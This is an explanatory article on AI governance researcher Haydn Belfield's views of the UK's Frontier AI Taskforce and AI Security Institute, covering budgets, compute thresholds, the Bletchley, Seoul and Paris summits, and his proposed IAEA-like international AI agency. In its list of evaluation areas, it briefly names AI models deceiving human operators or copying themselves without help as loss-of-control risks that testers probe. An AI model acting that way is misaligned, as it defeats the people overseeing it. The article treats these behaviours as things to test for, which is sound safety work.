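# Haydn Belfield on the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

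## Haydn Belfield and the UK body that tests AI models

Haydn Belfield is an AI governance researcher who joined the University of Cambridge in 2017 and has commented since 2023 on the UK government's attempt to test the most capable AI systems. Posting as HaydnBelfield on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, he pointed out in 2023 that the new UK body's £100 million was less than the United States had just promised for AI research institutes. He also complained that Britain had no penalties, incentives or standards to accompany the funding. Belfield (2024) outlined a far more ambitious system in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Government institutes would test each new generation of the most advanced models, and regulators could eventually hold back a release until the tests showed acceptable risk. An international agency would harmonise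 and monitor the national regimes.

The UK body began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its job has also changed.

### Career

Belfield came to the subject from politics and the study of catastrophic risk. In January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* profile page, he became a research associate and project manager at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that studies threats to the survival of humanity or civilisation. He had earlier worked as senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour MP in the shadow cabinet, the opposition's counterpart to the cabinet, with secondments to several general election and referendum campaigns, according to the centre's biography. He was also the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages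 people to use evidence to decide how to do the most good.

Most of his research concerns the security implications of AI. He co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on how criminals and states might exploit the technology, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how outsiders might check developers' claims about their systems. His doctoral thesis at Oxford is about why some arms control regimes succeed and others fail, and what lessons the record on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons offers for governing AI internationally. His later proposals reflect this training and borrow heavily from the institutions of the nuclear age.

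In a later biography, the University of Cambridge describes Belfield as a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI and its consequences, and as co-chair of the Global Politics of AI Project. He held both positions in February 2025, when *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) listed him as a co-author. He wrote the 2023 forum comment and the 2024 paper as a Cambridge academic, not as an employee of an AI company.

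Belfield had some ties to the institutions he wrote about, however. According to his Cambridge biographies, he has advised the UK, US and Singaporean governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD, as well as "leading technology companies". A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the 2024 paper. The 2025 memo's lead authors include Henry de Zoete, who was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work of setting up AISI. Belfield also has a background in Labour politics, which is relevant because he criticised the Conservative government that created the Taskforce.

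### The models and the tests

The Taskforce was first named after foundation models. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a UK government press release of 24 April 2023, describes these as AI systems that learn from huge volumes of text, images, video or audio and gain broad abilities across many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and can then adapt it to drafting letters, writing software or answering medical questions.

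A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission, which makes them worth stealing. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 would withstand an attack by a determined state. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met SL3, the level at which a developer could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Outside testers do not necessarily need a copy of the weights, because a developer can give them structured access, which lets them examine the model under agreed conditions.

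Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. According to the figures Belfield uses, OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, using a data centre that draws five gigawatts, roughly as much as a city of a million people.

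This growth matters to governments because training compute can be known in advance, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. A regulator that waits for evidence of danger may therefore act too late. A compute threshold instead triggers extra official scrutiny for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, on the assumption that the largest models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities. Belfield treats 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the GPT-4 figure, as the emerging standard, though the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. He concedes that the threshold is a crude proxy, but it spares smaller developers the paperwork.

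"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Belfield narrows it to foundation models that work with more than one kind of data, use more training compute than any earlier model, and may pose significant risks to national security. Very few firms meet this definition, and he thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. In a forum comment from February, apparently in 2023, he responded under the name HaydnBelfield to a forecast that big models would cost more than $100 million each to train by 2030. He wrote that if the forecast was right, academics, start-ups and open-source groups could not keep up and "Big Tech will be the only game in town". By September 2024 he expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, and then tens of billions.

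Belfield acknowledges that all of this assumes performance will keep improving reliably as developers add compute and data. He says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if that relationship broke down, or if giant data centres became unnecessary because algorithms improved or training could be spread over many sites.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out four areas for the institute's early tests:

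- dual-use capabilities, such as how far a model would help someone commit cybercrime or obtain a biological or chemical weapon;
- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and harm to privacy;
- the strength of the system's own safeguards, which testers probe with automated attacks and with attacks that people devise by hand;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

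Testers learn more from finding a dangerous capability than from failing to find one. If they get a model to give real help with a weapon, they know it can do so, but if they fail, the model may be harmless or they may not have asked in the right way. The government's paper treats this problem of how to ask as a research topic in its own right. Ministers therefore said that the institute would not declare any system "safe".

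### From Taskforce to institute

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts how British ministers had settled by 2022 on a "pro-innovation" strategy for AI. Existing regulators would police the uses of AI with a light touch, and nobody would regulate the underlying technology. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 strengthened doubts about whether this was enough. In March 2023 the government restated its approach in a white paper and announced a taskforce on foundation models in an update to its review of foreign and security policy.

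On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised the new body an initial £100 million, on top of about £900 million already set aside for a supercomputer and other computing facilities. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small and unusually independent unit that had secured COVID-19 vaccines for Britain, and it would likewise report directly to the two of them.

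At this stage, the UK government wanted the Taskforce mainly to build "sovereign" national capability rather than to test models. The aim was for public services to benefit from foundation models and for Britain to compete in making and using them. The Taskforce was to spend its funds on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was part of the plan, and Donelan called it the greatest capability the country could develop, but she presented it chiefly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would adopt the technology.

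On 18 June the UK government named Ian Hogarth as chair in its announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on progress in AI since 2018. He held investments in the industry, and agreed to sell personal stakes in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The Taskforce's main focus for the coming months would now be safety research, ahead of an international summit that Britain was to host that autumn. Ministers also said that leading AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. The announcement kept the aim of building up British capability but gave it less prominence.

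In September 2023 the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, which fitted its new emphasis on the most advanced systems. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the government presented the AI Safety Institute as the next step. It gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Investing in sovereign models was no longer one of its tasks. The institute was not a regulator, and developers still made the decisions about releasing their models.

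Britain had an official body to test frontier models before it had any rules for their developers. Ritchie and colleagues see this as the main difference from the EU, which legislated. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to introduce rules but had not done so by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues published their history. In February 2025 it renamed the institute again, to the AI Security Institute.

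### What Belfield has written about it

None of Belfield's texts considered here is mainly about the UK body, so his view has to be inferred from passing remarks and from what he writes about such institutes in general.

The 2023 forum comment is the most direct and the least substantial. Belfield was replying to another user's post about an American plan to let the public probe AI models for faults at a hacking conference. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) confirms that the administration announced the event in May 2023 and that it took place that August. Belfield called it "upcoming", so he must have written the comment between the announcement and the event. He wrote one sentence about the Taskforce, on its budget, and then turned to the white paper in a comparison he called "invidious". The comment is a quick reaction to a body that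 had barely started work, and it does not assess how well the Taskforce tested anything.

The 2024 paper runs to some forty pages and is by far the fullest statement of what Belfield thinks a testing regime should become. It is dated September 2024 but appeared on a public preprint server only in July 2025, five months after the institute was renamed. Belfield mentions the British institute several times. He lists it among the developments that had "profoundly changed the landscape" in little over a year, says its work uses compute thresholds, and mentions plans for joint tests with its American counterpart. Most of his argument, however, concerns the safety institutes of a dozen or so governments as a group. His expectations for the group apply to the UK's institute as a member, but he rarely singles it out for praise or blame.

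He is also cautious about committing himself. He presents the paper as an exploration of ideas that others had already raised, with "stylized" paths that might take years or decades, and repeatedly writes that regulators "could" take a step rather than that they "must". The paper grew out of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report he had written with many co-authors, but he chose the four institutions the paper describes and argues for them under his name alone.

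The memo on the summits, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published on 3 February 2025, is weaker evidence of his opinions. It has thirty authors, and Velasco and colleagues state that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. They credit the summits with helping to bring about national safety institutes, including Britain's, and recommend that future summits draw on the institutes' technical knowledge. Belfield is one of the main co-authors, but no passage is attributed to him.

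## Belfield's criticism of the £100 million Taskforce in spring 2023

In May 2023, soon after the Taskforce's launch, Belfield told the Guardian that the government was spending far too little on AI models and computing power. Around the same time, he added in his forum comment on the White House's AI measures that Britain had no rules or standards to go with the money.

### The Great British Cloud and BritGPT

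Belfield spoke to the Guardian about *Great British Cloud and BritGPT*, a report from Labour for the Long Term. The group develops policies for the Labour Party, which was then in opposition, on pandemics, climate change, emerging technologies and other long-term problems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Belfield as the report's author, so he was defending his own proposals as well as the group's.

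The report proposed spending £11 billion, of which £10 billion would fund a public cloud, supplying computing power over the internet as Amazon and Microsoft do commercially. The rest would fund BritGPT, a state-backed foundation model for public goods. Private firms underfund public goods because the benefits spread so widely that whoever pays for them cannot collect much of the return. Belfield counted AI safety research as a public good. A better way to find hidden faults in a model, for instance, would help every developer, including rivals of the firm that paid for the work.

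The group had asked for much less two months earlier. Labour for the Long Term's *Submissions to the 2023 National Policy Forum* (2023) proposed a "compute fund" to give researchers and civil society organisations free or subsidised computing power to develop socially beneficial applications or audit commercial AI systems. The group reasoned that the best models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which most academics, charities and small firms could not afford. It did not suggest that the state should build its own model.

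The centre-right think tank Onward had a similar idea that year. According to Information Age's *Think tank calls for Great British GPT*, it wanted a national "GB GPT", a fellowship programme to bring experts into government, and a British framework for evaluating models.

### How far short the money fell

Belfield said the government's pledges should have been about ten times larger, and his figures for both halves of the plan support this. The BritGPT figure below is the £11 billion minus the sum for the cloud.

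| | Government pledge | Belfield's plan | Plan as a multiple of pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | £100 million | £1 billion | 10 |
| Computing power | £900 million | £10 billion | 11 |
| Total | £1 billion | £11 billion | 11 |

The price of a leading model is a better yardstick than these multiples, which show how far the government fell short of Belfield's plan but not whether Britain needed it. Belfield estimated that GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train. At the exchange rate he used in his forum comment, the Taskforce's £100 million was worth about $126 million. It could have paid for one training run of that size, but the remaining $26 million would have had to cover staff, failed experiments and running the model for users. Meanwhile, OpenAI would have moved on to a better model.

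In his February comment, Haydn Belfield had said that the rising cost of big models would affect government investment and industrial strategy, among other areas. By his estimate, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already reached about the price forecast for 2030.

Britain was also short of computing power. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, put the country's share of world computing capacity in 2023 at 1.4%. Britain ranked tenth, behind Italy, Russia and Finland, down from third in 2005. DeepMind, the London company behind much of Britain's reputation in AI, had cited access to computing power as a reason for selling to Google. These facts support Belfield's case for more public computing, but they do not show that the state should train a rival to GPT-4. The AI Now Institute thought that British policy paid too much attention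 to frontier research and too little to whether ordinary businesses used AI.

### Stick, carrot or standards

Belfield made his second complaint in the forum comment, where he compared the Taskforce with the measures that the White House announced on 4 May 2023. The largest was $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes, which he pointed out was more than Britain's $126 million.

The comparison is weak. The American money averages $20 million per institute and funds research in fields such as climate, agriculture, public health and cybersecurity, whereas the Taskforce was a single body concerned with foundation models. The US economy is also roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain had promised far more relative to national income. Belfield's case for a bigger budget is much stronger when he compares the Taskforce's funding with the cost of training a model.

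On rules, Belfield wrote that Britain had "neither stick, carrot or standards". He took his examples of all three from the United States and the European Union.

Belfield's example of the stick, legal compulsion, was the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for developers and users of high-risk systems. He noted that governments themselves use much of the high-risk AI it covers, in areas such as education, health, policing and welfare.

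The incentive is the prospect of government contracts. The White House had announced that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, would publish draft guidance that summer on their use of AI. Belfield thought this sounded dull but would be important, because the federal government buys so much. Earlier guidance like this had told agencies to follow standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gave companies that wanted federal contracts a reason to meet those standards even where no law required it.

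Standards are agreed technical requirements that regulators can enforce and government buyers can ask for. NIST wrote them in the United States, and the EU was developing its own. Belfield saw a fair amount in common between the two.

Britain's white paper promised only a report, a year later, on whether new laws might be necessary. Belfield's contrast was somewhat generous to the EU and the US, since the AI Act was still a draft and the American guidance did not yet exist, but both had at least chosen which policy tools to use. Britain could have used the same ones, as Labour for the Long Term had suggested in March. It wanted a law requiring companies to assess the effects of their AI systems, and safety assurances as a condition of selling to the public sector.

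A larger budget would not have met this complaint, because the Taskforce would still have had no power to make developers act on its findings. Belfield later proposed binding rules to fill this gap.

### What a testing body needed

Belfield judged the budget against the cost of building a competitive model. That was reasonable in May 2023, because ministers had just launched the Taskforce mainly to develop sovereign capability. In June they shifted its focus to safety research, and testing other people's models takes far less money than training new ones.

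Jack Clark made detailed proposals for the Taskforce in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, published in July 2023. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce would examine, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity while on paternity leave. His first priority was for the Taskforce to be able to ask any frontier model any question. It could then check companies' claims about their systems, and government experts could look for dangerous uses before a model's release.

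Clark thought that 90% of this work required only an API, which lets a tester's software send prompts to a model on the developer's computers and receive the answers. The Taskforce would need to run a model itself only when no API existed, for example if a company's weights had leaked. He advised it to rent commercial cloud computing for this, because he expected government data centres to be too slow to work with.

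His proposed staff comes to between 15 and 20 people:

- three engineers to build the software for running models, two to maintain the computers and one to look after the collection of tests;
- five to ten researchers, engineers and subject experts to devise new tests;
- two project managers, a communications specialist and a full-time leader.

He excluded people who could train a foundation model, which he called "a far more expensive proposition". A team of 20 at £250,000 each, including overheads, would cost £5 million a year, a twentieth of the Taskforce's initial funding. Even with computing costs, £100 million would have funded such a team for years.

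Clark worried most about the state of the science. Many policymakers he had spoken to assumed that reliable tests for fairness or biological risk already existed, and he told them the reality was worse. The Taskforce would therefore need people who could invent tests as well as run them.

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, asked mostly for legal powers. Its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published on 21 July 2023, argued that the tests then available could not on their own certify a model as safe, and that developing better ones would take a lot of work. The company wanted tests during training as well as afterwards, and the power to stop a training run if the model failed. Banning only the release of a model would leave the developer with a finished model that someone could steal, leak or use inside the company.

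Conjecture also proposed two compute thresholds. Developers above the lower one would face audits and close monitoring. Training runs above the higher one would be illegal by default, until someone could show how to predict and control the resulting system. The Taskforce would inspect companies, track large training runs, and publish regular reports on AI progress and on companies' safety plans.

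Belfield differed from both Clark and Conjecture in wanting the British state to have a major model of its own. Clark hoped that governments and the public would gain more influence over powerful AI, but said he did not mean state-run AI. Conjecture wanted a public laboratory, a "CERN for AI" named after the European particle physics centre. Several countries would back it, and it would take the most dangerous research away from private firms. BritGPT would have been a national project that left those firms free to carry on.

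Belfield was closer to Conjecture than to Clark on regulation. Clark placed ideas for regulation below access and testing, partly because a new body that proposed rules would make enemies in government. Conjecture thought that tests without the power to halt training would be "a policy measure with no teeth". In his forum comment, Belfield also treated the lack of compulsion as a serious weakness, although he did not ask for anything as drastic as a ban on large training runs.

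A state-owned model might still have been useful for safety. Researchers could have studied how its behaviour developed during training and examined its inner workings, which an API does not usually allow. But they could have done much of this with a smaller model, or with one whose weights are freely available. BritGPT would also have become outdated quickly. If training runs came to cost billions of dollars each, as Belfield later expected, £1 billion would not have kept Britain at the frontier for long.

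The institute that succeeded the Taskforce has gained access to leading models without building one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. Belfield was therefore right that £100 million could not make Britain a serious competitor in building models, but the sum was a reasonable starting budget for testing them.

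### Public computing since 2023

Labour did not adopt BritGPT when it came to power in 2024. It first scrapped the previous government's supercomputer, then promised a new one in January 2025, as described in The Stack's *Keir Starmer wants to unleash AI on UK PLC*. The government's AI plan that month aimed to expand the country's computing capacity twentyfold. Nathan Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, doubted that it could. They put Britain's share of world capacity at 3%, much of it unsuited to AI, and pointed to expensive electricity and an ageing grid.

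Ministers chose to support private companies instead of building a national model. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th January 2025* (2025), the government said that Britain needed "our own Googles and Microsofts" and announced a team, the Sovereign AI Unit, to help promising AI firms obtain computing power, data and staff. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* later made computing a priority for the unit.

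The nearest thing to BritGPT is a commercial product. City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reported in June 2026 that the start-up Cosine would train a model, Lumen Sovereign, on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, using computing time from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies were helping to design it for tasks such as cybersecurity and money-laundering investigations. The state is supplying the computing power, as Belfield wanted, but the model is mainly for businesses. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also announced about £400 million for specialist AI chips.

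The argument over a national model continued into 2026, when the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* called the idea a mistake because Britain could not match American and Chinese spending. The institute proposed a national laboratory to adapt openly available models for hospitals, scientists and public services. This would keep some of BritGPT's public purpose at a much lower price.

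The public cloud Belfield proposed has made even less progress. A 2025 Guardian editorial complained that Britain had no domestic cloud industry and that the government's strategy did nothing to create one. Ministers have since relied partly on competition policy. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 1st June 2026*, 2026), Baroness Lloyd said the competition regulator was acting to make it easier for customers to move between cloud providers, including Amazon and Microsoft. She said the government's sovereign AI fund, whose priorities include infrastructure, was still at "a relatively early stage of development".

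## The Bletchley Park summit, the AI Safety Institute and an international agency

Most of the models Britain wanted to test came from American companies, so its new institute needed foreign developers and governments to cooperate. Ministers sought this cooperation at the AI Safety Summit, which brought about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

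### What the summit produced

On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In the text published by the UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in response, but each country remained free to choose its own rules.

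On the second day, a smaller group made a more specific agreement to work together on testing the next generation of models. The group was made up of ten countries, the EU and leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under the plan in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would make sure outsiders tested frontier models before and after release for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments would also share results where they safely could, and work towards common methods and eventually common standards.

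Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit, explained the reasoning to MPs a week later. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him saying that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no serious competitor. He expected commercial pressure to make such a delay much harder next time. Companies also lacked the knowledge of extreme cyber and biological threats that governments keep secret. But the declaration and the testing agreement were not binding, and Clifford conceded that the parties to the testing agreement could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

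China took no part in the testing agreement. Clifford denied any dispute. He said the organisers had always intended that session for like-minded countries, because the tests were intrusive and relied on long-standing security cooperation. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. He hoped that testing standards would become more alike over time, but thought it unlikely that China would ever join the same testing regime.

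The summit had two other results. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to chair a report on the state of the science, with advice from experts the participating countries would nominate. Clifford cautiously compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. South Korea and France also agreed to host further summits. The first would come after only six months because the organisers feared an annual cycle would be too slow.

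Participants also discussed ideas they left for later. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), these included putting voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and creating "gates" that a model would have to pass before release. Belfield's later scheme for domestic regulation contains versions of all three.

Belfield does not appear to have commented publicly on the summit at the time. He gave his views on what should follow it in his September 2024 paper.

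### Extreme risks and present harms

Before the summit opened, critics objected that its emphasis on catastrophe would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported several of these objections. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that develops generative models, said the focus on frontier risks favoured a few speculative dangers over more immediate ones. Gina Neff, who directed a Cambridge centre on technology and democracy, worried that a handful of companies would dictate the terms of the economy. Andrew Pakes of the Prospect trade union said the organisers had excluded workers, even though AI was already affecting recruitment and discipline at work.

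Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. He expected much more powerful models within a year, so he considered all the risks near enough to matter. He also denied that the summit had ignored bias. Researchers from the new institute had shown participants that a model gave less ambitious advice when a user's questions contained hints that they were working class. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told the same hearing that reports of a split between the two camps were "massively oversold".

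This was a fair answer on bias, but it did little to address the complaints from Neff and Pakes. Governments could use the testing agreement to find out whether a model discriminated against some users, but not to decide who should profit from AI or how employers should introduce it. Clifford himself called the industry's concentration in a few companies a big unanswered question.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a colleague of Belfield's at Cambridge, saw merit in both positions. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he called the agreement an important step forward, and he warned in *The AI Summit was a promising start* that extreme risks must not distract from existing problems such as bias and election misinformation.

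### Five phases towards an agency

In his 2024 paper, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safeguards and inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would develop safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help more countries share in the benefits. Belfield took this last task from the IAEA's founding statute, which charges it with promoting peaceful nuclear energy as well as guarding against military use. The AI agency would therefore encourage frontier development, as long as it was safe and secure.

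The idea was not new. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who had supported something similar in 2023, but Belfield thought that nobody had then worked out a substantive proposal. He set out a path in five phases, beginning with institutions that already existed:

1. The national institutes test a new generation of models. Belfield expected AISI and its counterparts to examine GPT-5, Claude 4 and their rivals during 2025. They would measure how much the models helped with cyberattacks or weapons, and whether they could plan over long periods or do AI research themselves. The institutes would share their findings at the summits and at meetings of their own network.
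2. The institutes develop that network. They would exchange information, such as the date on which a company planned to start training, and might specialise in different kinds of test. Once they agreed on the best way to run a test and adopted it at home, they would have created a standard. The summits would handle general policy and leave this technical work to the institutes.
3. Governments agree safeguards at the summits. They would define unacceptable levels of risk and what developers should do on reaching them, such as protecting more dangerous models more strongly against theft. A permanent secretariat could continue the work between summits and check that companies were keeping their promises.
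4. Monitoring begins. At first this would mean comparing companies' published commitments with their conduct, using the findings of AISI and other independent testers. Later, cryptographic methods could allow remote checks on data centres without revealing what their owners were computing.
5. Inspectors visit data centres. They would go only to the largest sites and might examine randomly chosen chips for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring features. Belfield gives neither AISI nor the summits a specific role in this phase.

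The early phases are attractive because they do not require a new treaty. Governments could learn from practical cooperation before deciding whether to give an international body any power over them. But Belfield does not explain when or how they would decide this. His phases do not include founding the agency, although monitoring and inspection would be difficult without an organisation with the staff and legal authority to do them.

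Belfield expected inspections to take a long time to set up. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. Soviet objections to site visits had held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against verification of the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar reasons to keep inspectors away from their chips and software.

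Belfield compared his plan with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would check whether each country regulated AI properly, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization oversees national aviation authorities. His agency could also examine individual companies and data centres. This would give governments better evidence but intrude more on national sovereignty.

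### Uranium and chips

Belfield bases the case for the nuclear model on how companies make frontier systems. They need scarce chips, housed in data centres so large and power-hungry that other countries can detect them. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the many kinds of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield therefore compares a training run to uranium enrichment, a difficult industrial process that outsiders can monitor.

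He used this comparison to answer the objection that AI is only software. He wrote that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes a lot of equipment and energy. Some said that countries disagreed too much about AI risk to found an agency, and he replied that tests would supply the missing evidence. He also rejected the claim that the IAEA had failed, noting that 178 of the UN's 193 members belonged to it.

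The nuclear comparison fits training much better than what happens afterwards. A thief has to physically move enriched uranium, which is in limited supply, but can copy a model's stolen weights any number of times and run them on far fewer chips than the developer needed for training. An inspector at the original data centre would never see those copies. Belfield would require strong security before a theft occurs, but no inspection regime could undo a theft.

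The analogy would also fail if frontier training stopped needing giant data centres, which Belfield allows is possible. Inspectors can watch a few large sites, but they would struggle to find a dangerous training run among thousands of ordinary ones.

Enforcement would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's safeguards. This could work because the US and its allies control the supply, and because buyers need new chips every few years to stay competitive.

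It would also make Chinese membership harder. Belfield thought the agency would probably consist of American allies, given US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He noted that his agreement would at least offer a way to relax controls that otherwise had no clear end. But an agency without China would lose much of the value of the nuclear model, since inspections matter most between countries that do not trust each other.

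### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024 had given Belfield reason for optimism when he wrote. Sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would keep the risks of their frontier models tolerable. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they included the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI as well as the leading American developers. The first draft of Bengio's report also appeared at the summit. However, China did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

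Ten countries and the EU also agreed at Seoul to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at the first summit, at Bletchley. China was not among the network's founders, although Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had called for such a network at Bletchley, as reported in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

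AISI had already begun the kind of work that Belfield wanted the network to expand. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before the Seoul summit, announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart and the results of tests on publicly available models. AISI had also released Inspect, its testing software, for others to use.

The French hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 added subjects such as jobs and culture. They were interested in sharing AI's benefits, which Belfield saw as part of what an international agency should do. He thought that countries concerned about security could still work on it in one of the summit's workstreams. In the memo he co-wrote, Velasco and colleagues were more worried about a loss of focus. They recommended a core track on advanced AI for the leading countries and companies, a more open track on using AI in the public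 interest, and a small permanent team to support each host.

The Paris summit did not provide that focus. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, criticised the summit for replacing caution with "boosterism" and revealing deep divisions between governments. China signed the final declaration, but Britain and the United States refused. This was especially awkward for Belfield's plan, which relied on the US and its allies agreeing safeguards first.

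Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that the next hosts had accepted the event as "the AI safety summit". But France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Safety was still discussed in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a session at which AI Safety Connect, a group that holds meetings alongside the summits, brought together officials, companies and academics to discuss how far safety measures lagged behind the technology. Such a discussion falls far short of governments agreeing on safeguards for an agency to enforce.

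Some of the monitoring Belfield imagined has developed elsewhere. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how AI companies, many of them signatories of the Seoul commitments, submitted their first reports through an OECD-centred process. These reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but the companies write them themselves. Belfield wanted independent testers to check such accounts.

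### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This strengthened the objection that the institute did not take present harms seriously, which Clifford had tried to answer in 2023 by pointing to its work on class bias.

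The narrower remit is defensible, because security services know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not, and other regulators can deal with discrimination. It also suits much of Belfield's argument, since he defines frontier AI partly by its risks to national security. But he expected the institutes to study effects on society too, and a security body may find it harder to share its methods with countries outside its alliances. His paper predates the change, so it does not show whether he would have supported it.

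The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests of models in different languages and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This joint testing is close to the second of Belfield's five phases. The network can help its members measure risks consistently, but it cannot force developers to reduce them.

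## What a state testing body needs: staff, access to models and legal powers

AISI has no more power over developers in Britain than the international network has over those abroad. It has recruited the kind of technical staff that the British government largely lacked in 2021, and it now gets access to leading models before their release. But developers grant this access voluntarily, and Britain has adopted none of the binding rules that Belfield outlined in 2024.

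### Staff

Belfield's early proposals would have put most of the expertise outside government. He contributed the section on research funding to Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther's *Future Proof* (2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. He recommended a pool of computing power, costing about £35 million a year, for researchers working on AI safety or socially beneficial applications, who could also use it to audit commercial and government AI systems. He also wanted more public money for technical safety research, perhaps through the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. He did not propose that the state test models itself.

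Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who contributed the report's section on AI, argued for expertise inside government. They proposed a £1.5 million-a-year scheme, modelled on the American TechCongress programme, to place AI experts in Parliament and the civil service. They also wanted technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and training for existing officials. Two further proposals, to track progress in AI and to stress-test computer systems, would have cost another £800,000 a year. The Taskforce's initial £100 million could have paid for the scheme and these two proposals for more than 40 years.

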